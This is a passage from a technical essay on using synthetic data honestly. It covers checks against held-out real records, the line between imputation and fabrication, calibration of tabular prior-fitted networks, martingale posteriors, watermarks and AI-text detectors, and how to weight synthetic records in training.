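The false alarms in clinical trials suggest that synthetic data should be compared with real data rather than with a theoretical distribution. Real measurements may be skewed, rounded or correlated, and a second set of real records will share those features. The developer should therefore keep some real records away from the generator and use them for four checks.

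1. **Ratio of variances.** Divide the variance of the generated records by that of the real ones, for each variable and within important groups.
2. **Extreme cases.** Choose a threshold in advance and count how many records of each kind lie beyond it.
3. **Repeated batches.** Generate several batches and see whether they differ by as much as chance requires.
4. **A classifier.** Train a model to tell real records from generated ones and test it on records it hasn't seen.

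For the clinic, with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated readings to compare, the expected results are as follows:

| Check | Generator with the right spread | Generator with a standard deviation of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of variances | 1 | 0.64 |
| Generated readings more than 20 from the mean | 46 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of the averages of batches of 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 50% | 55% |

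Variance ratios vary more by chance in small samples. When the true spreads are equal, 95% of ratios fall between 0.88 and 1.13 with 1,000 readings of each kind, but between 0.67 and 1.48 with 100. A small clinic could therefore easily miss the fault. It would also have only about five real patients beyond the threshold of 20, too few for a useful comparison.

Comparing repeated batches is better for detecting duplication than for detecting a slightly narrow spread. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a psychology paper in which 25 people in one experiment and 24 in another supposedly estimated the size of a coin. When sorted, the two lists of estimates were almost identical. Generated batches that match this closely probably contain repeated material. Batches that differ too much suggest that the generator has changed. ChatGPT changed between April and July 2023, and Bisbee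 and colleagues got different distributions from the same prompt in those two months.

Checking one variable at a time misses broken relationships, such as the link between age and death that the tuned CTGAN lost. A classifier trained on all the variables together to distinguish real records from generated ones could detect such a loss. But it might also distinguish them by a trivial difference, such as decimal places in the generated ages, so the developer needs to check which features it relies on. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier had enough data to learn from.

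### Why good synthetic data can still mislead

A dataset can pass all four checks and still give error bars that are far too narrow. Suppose the average of the clinic's 100 patients is 1 too high, which is a typical error for a sample of that size. A generator copies their average and standard deviation exactly and produces 10,000 records. The spread is right, there are enough extreme cases, and the batches differ as they should. The best possible classifier could tell the generated readings from those of new patients only 52% of the time.

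But the naive standard error is 0.1, so the estimate is off by ten standard errors. Even a perfect copy would contain only 100 patients' worth of information.

The clinic could detect the error by collecting more real data, but it would need about 800 new patients for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1. It could then estimate the average directly from those patients, with a standard error of 0.35.

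### Where imputation ends and fabrication begins

A statistician who fills in missing data and a fraudster who invents a patient may both draw plausible values from a model, so tests on the values can't reliably distinguish imputed data from fabricated data. Tests for too little variation catch people who imitate chance badly, but a fraudster with a good generator could pass them.

Imputation differs from fabrication in what the person tells others about the values. The clinic whose machine failed for 50 of its 100 patients does nothing wrong if it fills the gaps, marks the 50 values as imputed and reports a standard error of 1.58. If it marks the values but reports the naive standard error of 1, it makes a statistical mistake that a reader can correct, because the imputed values are marked. If it presents the 50 values as measurements, it fabricates data, even if its average happens to be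 right.

Even if the clinic reported the right standard error, it would still need to mark the imputed values. Otherwise, someone who later reanalysed the table or trained a model on it would count 100 measurements when there were only 50. Honest imputation therefore requires disclosing which values were imputed and accounting for their uncertainty in the analysis.

Data can also cross this line without anyone intending it. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that statistical patterns can show that a publication is unreliable, but that only an investigation can establish whether the cause was fraud or honest error. The same applies to generated text. A developer may describe its synthetic data openly, and a hospital may know which notes a language model drafted, but if the text loses its provenance labels when someone copies it into another dataset,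 the next developer will treat it as observation.

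## When training on synthetic data gives honest uncertainty

A model can learn honest uncertainty from synthetic data if the records come from many different guesses about the world, each used in proportion to its plausibility. The variation between the guesses then represents what isn't known. If every record comes from the same guess, that variation is missing, and an interval that treats the records as real data shrinks as the generator produces more of them.

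### Learning from millions of invented tables

TabPFN is a neural network that predicts one column of a table from the others. It is a prior-fitted network, a type of model trained on millions of invented tables, each following its own made-up rule. During training, it is given some complete rows of a table and predicts the missing label in another row. Given a table of real patients, it reads the labelled rows as input and predicts the outcomes of new patients without further training.

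Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved that this procedure teaches Bayesian prediction. Let $D$ be the labelled rows, $x$ a new row and $y$ its label. If the network gives the label a probability $q(y\mid x,D)$, its average log loss over the simulated tables is

$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\bigr]=\mathrm{E}_{x,D}\Bigl[H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\bigr)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

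This is the earlier formula for a student trained on faithful labels, now averaged over whole datasets. The loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, and $p$ is the Bayesian prediction:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)\,dt$$

It averages over every possible rule $t$, weighted by how plausible the rule is given the labelled rows.

In the earlier example, three patients with unusual symptoms were all infected, and Laplace's rule gave the next such patient a 0.8 chance of infection. Suppose a developer simulates a million clinics with four such patients each, and draws each clinic's infection rate uniformly between 0 and 1. The first three patients are infected in about 250,000 clinics, and the fourth is infected too in about 200,000 of those. A model trained on this data therefore gets the lowest log loss by answering 0.8 when the first three patients are infected.

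Simulating a billion clinics would bring the network's output closer to 0.8, not 1. The infection rate varies between clinics, so the training data include many clinics where three infections in a row were a coincidence.

The proof describes the best possible network, and real networks come close to it. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared a network's predictions with those of a slow but nearly exact Bayesian calculation on realistic simulated tables. The gap was small and mostly confined to table sizes that were rare in training. In *Universal priors* (2026), a network trained on simulated estimation problems also came very close to the exact Bayesian answer.

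Some error remains no matter how many tables the developer simulates. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies of the same network from different random starts, and the copies still disagreed when they were trained on more tables or made larger. Averaging the copies' predictions consistently improved the results.

### What the proof assumes

The answer of 0.8 is right only if real infection rates have the same distribution as the simulated ones. Suppose the developer draws the simulated rates from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, so that in most clinics nearly everyone or nearly no one is infected. After the same three infections, the best answer for those clinics is $3.1/3.2$, or 0.97. If real rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the network is overconfident by 0.17, and simulating more clinics from the same distribution won't help.

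With more real patients, the two networks would give closer answers. If 24 of 30 patients were infected, the network trained on evenly spread rates would answer 0.78 and the other would answer 0.80.

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on another network of this type, states that the network works better on a real table the more closely that table resembles the simulated ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) likewise states that the theory guarantees calibration only for tasks that the simulator adequately captures.

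*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious way that a mismatch between simulated and real tasks can do harm. In common simulators, patients' characteristics are related to the rule that determines their outcomes, so a network learns to use the characteristics as a clue to the rule. If no simulated task matches the real one, the network may favour tasks with similar patient characteristics over tasks with the right link between characteristics and outcomes. For example, if skewed blood tests appeared mainly in simulated tables with easily predicted outcomes, the network might treat any real table of skewed blood tests as easy to predict and be overconfident.

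### Calibration on real tables

Whether real tables are similar enough is a question for experiment. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, tested tabular networks and older methods on 160 public classification tables, with at most 5,000 rows for training. These are the medians for some of the models:

| Model | What it learned from before seeing the table | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
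|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Simulated tables | 90.2% | 0.018 |
| TabDPT 1.3 | Real tables | 90.1% | 0.018 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Nothing | 88.3% | 0.029 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Nothing | 88.6% | 0.031 |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and RealMLP, a conventional neural network, both learn only from the table at hand. TabPFN-3.5 was better calibrated than either, and about as well calibrated as a network trained on real tables. This is strong evidence against the idea that synthetic training data must cause overconfidence.

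The medians don't show how poor calibration was on some tables. TabPFN-3.5's ECE was above 0.05 on a quarter of the tables. Calibration errors tended to be larger where similar rows often had different labels.

On another 81 tables, the models predicted a number and gave an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Overall, the tabular networks' intervals came close to 90% coverage. Every model's coverage was lower in the part of the table where its intervals did worst, but only slightly for TabPFN-3.5.

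Public tables record patients' outcomes but not their true risks, so Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and registered the analysis in advance. In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, TabPFN-3.5's predictions were about as far from the true risks as those of the reference method, penalised logistic regression. They were closer in the other four, which all had 200 patients and a 3% event rate.

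Ebrahim also measured the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 for one whose predicted risks are too extreme. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, the reference method's median slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, so it was clearly overconfident. TabPFN-3.5's was between 1.02 and 1.19 in the scenarios with 200 or 500 patients, so it was slightly underconfident.

TabICLv2, another network trained on simulated tables, did worse. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, its average predicted risk was more than a fifth too low. Its developers set its temperature to 0.9, which pushes its predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1. When Ebrahim reset the temperature to 1 in scenarios with 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, the error fell by up to about half. Much of the overconfidence in those scenarios therefore came from a setting applied after training rather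 than from the synthetic data.

Calibration can still suffer when an outcome is rare. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found that TabPFN was well calibrated on balanced tables but biased towards the more common class on unbalanced ones. Ebrahim's results suggest that the newest version handles a 3% event rate about as well as logistic regression. But even with 3,000 patients, both methods met the study's basic calibration criteria in at most half of the samples at that rate.

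Real data doesn't have to closely resemble simulated data in every respect. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), TabPFN ranked best of the methods compared on log loss and expected calibration error when the tables contained numerical summaries of images, text and audio. The researchers had to shorten the summaries first, because the full ones worsened TabPFN's calibration.

Calibration is harder to maintain when the new patients differ from the labelled ones. On real clinical data, Ebrahim found that no model stayed calibrated when the event rate differed between populations, though data from 500 local patients was enough to correct most of the error. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a similar weakness in predictive performance. Tuned conventional neural networks still did best on very large tables and on tests of predictions for a new group, such as an unseen hospital, or for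 a later period. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on the group and time tests when the tables had no more than 100,000 rows.

### Teaching a language model to draw at random

Nobody knows the true distribution of real tables, so any simulator of tables is partly a guess. For some tasks, however, the right distribution is known exactly. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked language models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. Chat models give the same few numbers far too often.

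The researchers fine-tuned 12 models, with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. They tried two kinds of training target. A hard target is a single number drawn from the right distribution, which the model trains on as ordinary text. A soft target contains the exact probability of every possible next token.

Suppose the possible answers are 12, 17 and 25, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and each digit is one token. The soft target for the first digit is 0.6 for "1" and 0.4 for "2". If the first digit is "1", the soft target for the second is 0.5 for "2" and 0.5 for "7".

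Both kinds of target worked. The table gives the typical error on the unfamiliar families for three of the models. The error is the average distance by which a model's numbers would have to move to match the right distribution, as a fraction of the range that contains its middle 90%:

| Model | Before | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
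| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Across all 12 models, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. Both hard and soft targets worked, which fits the earlier argument about faithful samples and soft labels. Training with hard targets used 32 fresh numbers for each prompt and took 1,988 steps, compared with 189 for soft targets, because one hard target contains much less information. With the same number of steps, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference. Soft targets require the developer to list every possible answer with its probability, while hard targets require only a way to draw samples.

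The training also carried over to requests that don't mention a distribution. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday 80% of the time before training. After either kind of training, its most common answer came up about 40% of the time. Gemma-3-27B named one of its four most common cities in 74% of its answers before training, 15% after training on soft targets and 24% after training on hard ones.

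But the training substantially lowered scores on school arithmetic problems. For 8 of the 12 models, the soft-target and hard-target versions both did worse than the original on an average of five short ability tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets and 0.39 with hard ones. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without any reasoning makes models less likely to work through a problem. Soft targets also made seven models worse at writing multiple-choice questions in the required format.

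The result concerns randomness in the world, not a model's own ignorance. A model that can imitate a fair die may not be able to estimate how often its answers about medicine are right, and Baldelli and colleagues distinguish the two abilities. Still, the experiment shows that training on generated answers doesn't have to narrow a model's output. The answers were entirely synthetic, but they made the output more varied because they were drawn from an exact probability distribution.

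### An urn that measures ignorance

You can also use generated data to measure how much a single real dataset leaves unknown. Suppose an urn holds 2 red balls and 8 blue ones, representing ten patients, two of them infected. You draw a ball at random, return it with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. Each added ball is a synthetic patient and changes the odds for the next.

In any one run, the share of red balls settles down. If it has settled at 0.30 after 10,000 draws, an analyst who treated all the balls as real patients would report a standard error of about 0.005, and further draws would hardly change the share. But a second run might settle at 0.11, and a third at 0.19.

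Over many runs, the final shares follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution. Its mean is $2/10=0.20$, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{2+8+1}}\approx0.12$$

About 95% of the runs end between 0.03 and 0.48. This range fairly reflects how much can be learned from ten patients, and the spread of the runs is close to the usual standard error of 0.13 for a proportion of 0.2 in a sample of ten. Any single run looks almost certain, so the true uncertainty appears only when many runs are compared.

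The extra balls don't push the share in either direction on average. If there are $r$ red balls among $m$, the expected share after the next draw is

$$\frac rm\cdot\frac{r+1}{m+1}+\left(1-\frac rm\right)\frac{r}{m+1}=\frac rm$$

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2023) built a general method on this idea, called predictive resampling, in *Martingale Posterior Distributions*. They argue that uncertainty about a quantity comes from the observations nobody has made. So they use a model that predicts each record from all the earlier ones to simulate the rest of the population, then calculate the quantity from the completed data. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of answers, the martingale posterior. With an ordinary Bayesian model, this is the usual Bayesian posterior, but the method also works with models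 that have no explicit prior.

Returning the extra ball is essential. If every draw came from the original ten balls, the urn would be a fixed generator, and all the long runs would end near 0.20. After 10,000 draws, the standard deviation between them would be only 0.004. With the extra ball, each run behaves as if its infection rate had first been drawn from a Beta(2, 8) distribution and then held fixed. This supplies the fresh parameters that Rubin's combining rules require.

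Training a model on samples drawn faithfully from its own predictions amounts to a single run of the urn, so the estimate looks almost certain even though another run could have settled on a different value.

Predictive resampling can be no better than its predictions. If none of the ten patients had been infected, the urn would contain only blue balls, every run would end at zero, and the estimate would have no uncertainty. Adding one imaginary ball of each colour, as in Laplace's rule, gives a more sensible answer, with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

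Hülskamp and colleagues cite two studies that compute martingale posteriors from a prior-fitted network's predictions. This separates the uncertainty from having only a small table of real data from the randomness of the outcomes. Both studies keep the network fixed, so they can't detect errors that come from its training.

### Overconfidence with a perfect simulator

Those training errors can matter a lot. In simulation-based inference, scientists estimate the hidden settings of a process, such as the mass of a particle, from what they observe. They draw possible settings from a prior, run a simulator with each, and train a network to estimate the settings from the simulator's output. Müller and colleagues point out that prior-fitted networks work similarly, since both methods learn only from simulated samples.

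Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022), in *A Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?*, checked whether such estimates are honest. They simulated observations with known settings and counted how often the regions that should contain the true settings did. Every method they tested could be overconfident. The test observations came from the same simulator as the training data, so a mismatch with reality can't explain the result. The log-loss proof assumes unlimited simulations and perfect training, but a network trained on too few simulations can learn chance patterns in them as if they were real.

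Averaging several independently trained networks made the estimates more reliable, as it did for Hülskamp and colleagues. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022) proposed another remedy, a training condition that makes the estimates more cautious when there are few simulations. With unlimited simulations, the exact answer is still the best one under this condition.

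Neither remedy helps if the simulator or the prior is wrong. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) corrects the network's estimates using separate calibration observations whose true settings are known. In one test, based on a wind tunnel, the simulations gave too much weight to a narrow range of settings, while the calibration data covered the whole range evenly. An earlier correction method did no better on this test when given more calibration observations. Both methods require some of the data collection that simulation was meant to avoid, though collecting a few hundred or a thousand observations may be practical where collecting millions is not.

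### When synthetic and real data don't overlap

How wrong a simulator can be before training on it fails depends on what it leaves out. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies classifiers trained on synthetic examples and applied to real ones, assuming that the same rule connects examples to labels in both.

If the synthetic data cover everything that occurs in reality, a classifier that does well on them will also do well on real data. Suppose that no group of patients is more than ten times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. A classifier that makes avoidable mistakes on 1% of synthetic patients can then make them on at most 10% of real ones, and more synthetic data will reduce both figures. The classifier can still learn about groups that are rare in the synthetic data, but it needs many synthetic records to do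 so.

The guarantee does not cover real cases that the generator never produces. A flexible enough network can be almost perfect on synthetic data and wrong about nearly all of those cases, and no amount of synthetic data would reveal the errors. This can happen even when the two datasets look nearly identical. For example, if real readings always ended in an odd digit and generated ones in an even digit, every generated reading would be right next to a real one, but the datasets would share no values. In principle, a network could answer correctly when the last digit is even and reverse its answers when it is odd.

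Odunlami and colleagues prove that if a network's log odds and the true log odds both change only gradually with the input, then each synthetic example the network classifies correctly is surrounded by a region where its answer stays correct. The region is larger where both log odds are far from zero. The extra error on real data is at most the probability that a real case falls outside all these regions. A developer can't calculate that probability without knowing something about the real cases.

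The researchers then looked for the worst case in practice. They took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, had a model describe each one, and used four recent image generators to produce 32,200 counterparts from the descriptions. Another network distinguished real images from generated ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two sets hardly overlap. A classifier trained on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones misclassified 99.25% of real images and at most 0.5% of generated ones.

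Odunlami and colleagues stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. They also trained 90 networks of different designs on generated images alone. The networks that did better on generated images usually did better on real ones too, and for one generator, the error on generated images explained 92% of the variation in the error on real ones. Because the generated and real images barely overlap, they attribute this relationship to the built-in tendencies of neural networks, but nobody can yet derive a guarantee from those tendencies.

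Hülskamp and colleagues divide the error of prior-fitted networks in the same way, into error on real tasks that the simulator could have produced and error on tasks it never could. Training doesn't determine the network's answers on the second group, so they may be good or bad. Hülskamp and colleagues expect independently trained copies to disagree more on those tasks. That disagreement could serve as a warning, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that all the copies share.

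Odunlami and colleagues measured errors, not confidence, but calibration tests have the same limitation. A classifier that is 99% sure of every answer and classifies 99% of generated images correctly is perfectly calibrated on them. Only tests on real images can show whether that confidence is justified beyond generated ones.

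## Labelling and weighting synthetic records in training

Giving synthetic records less weight than real ones can keep error bars from becoming too narrow. But the right weight depends on where a record came from, and people often lose that information when they copy a dataset.

### What a provenance label should contain

If a label contains only the word "synthetic", a later user can delete the record but can't judge how far to trust it. That takes more detail:

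| Entry | Example | What a later user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and version | A chat model, July 2023 release | Treat its records as one source with shared mistakes, and find them again if someone discovers a fault |
| Prompt or conditions | "Rewrite this web page" | Separate rewritten facts from invented ones, and undo deliberate changes in how common a case is |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.5, no top-p | Judge whether the answers are too uniform, and sometimes reverse the effect |
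| Filters | Kept 68 of 100 answers after a laboratory check | Correct for uneven rejection |
| Real data behind the generator | 100 patients from one clinic | Work out a weight, and check for overlap with their own data |

In the earlier example of two infections, a user who knows that the temperature was 0.5 can take the square root of the odds to turn 16 to 1 back into the original 4 to 1. If the user knows that the laboratory filter kept 64 of 80 patients with infection A but only 4 of 20 with infection B, they can count each A label as 1.25 patients and each B label as 5, which restores the original 80 and 20. Nobody can restore an answer that top-p sampling removed, but a user who sees the setting knows that answers may be missing.

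The generator's name alone is a poor guide to how useful a synthetic record is for training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had the same language model rewrite web pages and write new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. Models trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on ordinary web text, but models trained only on the chapters had a notably higher loss. Text rewritten by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was better training data than text rewritten by the 3-billion version, but text from the 70-billion version was no better than text from the 8-billion one and sometimes worse.

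### Watermarks

Most text on the web has no provenance label, but a generator can build a watermark into its text as a substitute. When several next words are plausible, a secret key influences the choice, and a detector checks whether the choices fit the key more often than they would by chance. Google added its SynthID-Text watermark to its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), studied users' ratings of about 20 million responses with and without it.

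Watermark detection is still unreliable for short texts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested SynthID-Text at a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detector caught 39% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code it did barely better than chance, because code allows so little choice of tokens that 25% to 31% of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. SynthID-Text also has a trained detector, but *TextSeal* (2026) points out that this detector's false-alarm rate isn't guaranteed.

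*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that paraphrasing removed nearly all the watermarks that were detectable beforehand. A watermarked web page could therefore lose its watermark when a developer has a model rewrite it as training data.

### Detectors

Other detectors look for the style of generated text and need no cooperation from the generator's developer. They can be very accurate on clean examples. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 generated ones.

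Published text is harder to label. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles, and the two detectors disagreed on 118. The false-alarm rate also depends on the cutoff for counting text as AI-written. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted lower-confidence verdicts.

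The best evidence about web text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The study's main detector, an open version of Pangram, used a threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate. But it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text to find. In a benchmark, it caught 72% of generated English texts and 36% of non-English ones.

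A developer can use these rates to estimate the effect of filtering. Of 1,000 English pages, about 328 now contain AI text. The detector would flag roughly 236 of them, along with 30 human-written pages. Of the 734 pages left, 92, or about 13%, would still contain AI text. Of 1,000 bilingual pages, about 202 contain AI text, and the detector would flag more human-written pages (227) than AI ones (145).

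A newer commercial version, Pangram 4, did much better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71% of the non-English texts. But its developer charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could afford it only for a small sample, and running it on a corpus of trillions of tokens would cost far more.

A record's weight also depends on which model wrote it, and detectors are much worse at identifying the model than at telling whether a text is synthetic. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to recognise seven language models from their writing about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original texts, 53.1% after another model paraphrased them and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. A separate test for whether a text was generated remained almost perfect.

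Armstrong also used a classifier's scores to choose which generated texts to train on over three rounds. The models got worse at about the same rate as when texts were chosen by how predictable they were or at random. The experiment was too small to prove that the methods are equally good. It also didn't test the main use of a label, which is to separate real records from synthetic ones, because all the candidates came from the same model.

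### Telling the model which text is synthetic

Developers can also put the label in the training text, so that the model learns to treat real and synthetic data as separate kinds. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes an image generator that received a short description with every training example, such as "real photograph" or "synthetic picture of text". Its developers wanted it to learn spelling from the synthetic pictures without changing how it draws signs in ordinary street scenes.

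*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple formula for what happens without such a label. If the training text comes from several sources $f$, the model has to guess the source from the words so far:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_f p(\text{next}\mid\text{context},f)\,p(f\mid\text{context})$$

Suppose the diagnosis is infection A in 80% of real notes on patients with certain symptoms, and in 94% of generated notes, which were sampled at a low temperature. A model is trained on equal numbers of both, without labels. If the start of a note gives no clue to its source, the model's probability for A is 0.87. If the note is written in the polished style of a chatbot, the probability moves towards 0.94, although the patient's symptoms haven't changed. A model trained with labels marking each note as real or generated can give 0.80 when the user asks for a real note.

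The label helps only where the model has seen enough real notes to learn how they differ from synthetic ones. If every note about a rare disease is synthetic, a model asked for a real one has to extrapolate from other diseases. Neither of these papers tests calibration, so the claim that labels improve it is a prediction from the formula.

### A weight for each synthetic record

Labels make it possible to calculate a weight. The clinic has readings from 100 real patients with a standard deviation of 10, so their mean has a standard error of 1. Suppose an outside generator, trained on other people's data, has a mean that is typically off by 2 in either direction, and that this error has nothing to do with which patients the clinic saw. If the clinic puts a weight $w$ on its own mean and $1-w$ on the generator's, the variance of the result is

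$$w^2\times1^2+(1-w)^2\times2^2$$

The variance is smallest at $w=4/(1+4)=0.8$, where it is also 0.8 and the standard error is 0.89. The clinic would get the same standard error from 125 real patients, so the generator adds as much precision as 25 more real patients would, and its effective sample size is 25.

Drawing more records can't raise it above 25. With $N$ records, the synthetic mean has a variance of $4+100/N$, and each record should count as $1/(1+N/25)$ of a real patient:

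| Synthetic records | Worth in real patients | Weight of each record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 24.4 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 24.9 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 25.0 | 0.000025 |

If the clinic instead pooled 10,000 synthetic records with its own 100 at full weight, the generator's mean would almost entirely determine the pooled mean. The pooled mean's true standard error would be 1.98, about twice as large as with no synthetic data, while the naive standard error would be 0.10.

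In training, the developer multiplies each synthetic record's loss by 0.0025. Simeone and Romano describe a formal Bayesian version of this, called generalized Bayesian learning, in which a factor $\lambda$ on the data term controls how far the data can outweigh the prior. Applying a factor of 0.0025 only to the synthetic records gives the clinic's mean the correct standard error of 0.89. A neural network trained on the same weighted loss would balance the real and synthetic records correctly, but it still wouldn't produce its own error bar.

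A generator fitted only to the clinic's 100 patients deserves no weight at all for this purpose, because it repeats their error exactly.

### The golden ratio

Old synthetic data can be valuable when the real data they were based on no longer exist. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) considers developers who collect new real data in every round but can't keep the old data, for example because privacy law prevents them from retaining patient records. The previous generator is then the only remaining source of information about earlier patients.

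Suppose the clinic measures 100 new patients each year and adds 100 records from last year's generator, whose mean has variance $v$. The new patients' mean has a variance of 1 and the synthetic mean has a variance of $v+1$. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the new generator a variance of $(v+1)/(v+2)$. After many years this stops changing, so

$$v=\frac{v+1}{v+2},\qquad v^2+v=1,\qquad v=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx0.618$$

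The best weight on the real data is also 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This weight gives a standard error of 0.79, compared with 1 for the new patients alone and 0.82 if the clinic simply pools the two sets.

The best constant weight on the real data is $(\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k)/2$, where $k$ is the number of real records divided by the number of synthetic ones. With 10,000 synthetic records a year, the weight is 0.095, because last year's generator carries information from many earlier years and its records together hold about as much information as 950 patients. With this weight, the standard error falls to 0.31. Pooling all records at full weight gives a true standard error of 0.71 and a naive standard error of 0.10.

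He, Xu and Cheng prove the same formula for ordinary regression models and for estimating a whole distribution. In their test on census records, with equal numbers of real and synthetic records per round, the error was lowest at a weight near 0.62. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same weight for models that fit their training data perfectly. It also proves that real data should never get less than half the weight. This doesn't contradict the figure of 0.095, because the paper's method pairs every real outcome with exactly one synthetic outcome.

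Golden-ratio weighting is a way to cope with deleted data. If the clinic could keep every real reading, its standard error after 100 years would be 0.1 instead of 0.79.

The theory also assumes that the generator has the right form, so that all its error comes from limited samples. In the tests in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, weighting didn't prevent the harm from synthetic data, and the best weight on those data was close to zero. The clinic's formula suggests why both results can be right. A lasting error makes synthetic data less useful as real data accumulate. A generator with a lasting error of 2 is worth 25 patients, which is a fifth of the total when there are 100 real patients but only 0.025% when there are 100,000.

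### Ignoring confident tokens

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed their loss function to down-weight synthetic text without labels. It ignores tokens that the model already gives a probability above 0.9. They observed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to tokens in its own output than to tokens in unseen text, so they treat high confidence as a sign of synthetic text.

The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models of about a billion parameters over six stages. In each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text and the researchers added one new batch of real text. With Wikipedia articles, the Llama model's final average score was 61.1% with the new loss function and 59.4% with the ordinary one. But when the model had seen only real text, the gap was just as large (67.8% to 65.9%), so the new loss function may simply suit this kind of training. The paper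 also reports that the new loss function delayed a serious loss of knowledge by a factor of 2.3, though the paper's conclusion gives 1.7.

This loss function in effect caps the model's predicted probabilities at around 0.9. Suppose the next token is "the" 97% of the time. When the model's probability for "the" is below 0.9, training pushes it up towards 0.97. Above 0.9, the model learns only from the 3% of cases where another token appears, which push the probability back down. It therefore settles around 0.9, whether the text is real or synthetic. That would fit the slight underconfidence that Sumit and colleagues found with the same threshold. The cap would reduce a sharpened probability of 0.94 to around 0.9, but it would not lower one of 0.87, even if the right value were 0.80.

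### Mixing ratios in pretraining

Developers of large language models usually try several shares of synthetic text and keep the one that works best, rather than deriving a weight. Kang and colleagues did this with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. For pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopaedic style, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For pages rewritten as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbook chapters, it was often below 5% in small runs. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

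The best share of synthetic data can also rise with the size of the model. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), it was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes the technique behind these figures. Developers find pairs of related documents in the training data, train a model to write one from the other, and add its output to the same data, without using an outside generator.

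Synthetic text can help a language model learn more from the real text, because a model that reads a page a few times misses a lot, including how the page relates to others. By contrast, a generator fitted to the clinic's own patients is worth nothing, because averaging 100 readings already uses all the information they contain about the mean. Synthetic text still isn't independent evidence, so repeating a false claim from the original pages doesn't make it more likely to be true.

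These studies chose their ratios by loss and test scores, so 30% may not be the best share for calibration or for rare cases.

### When the generator's error is unknown
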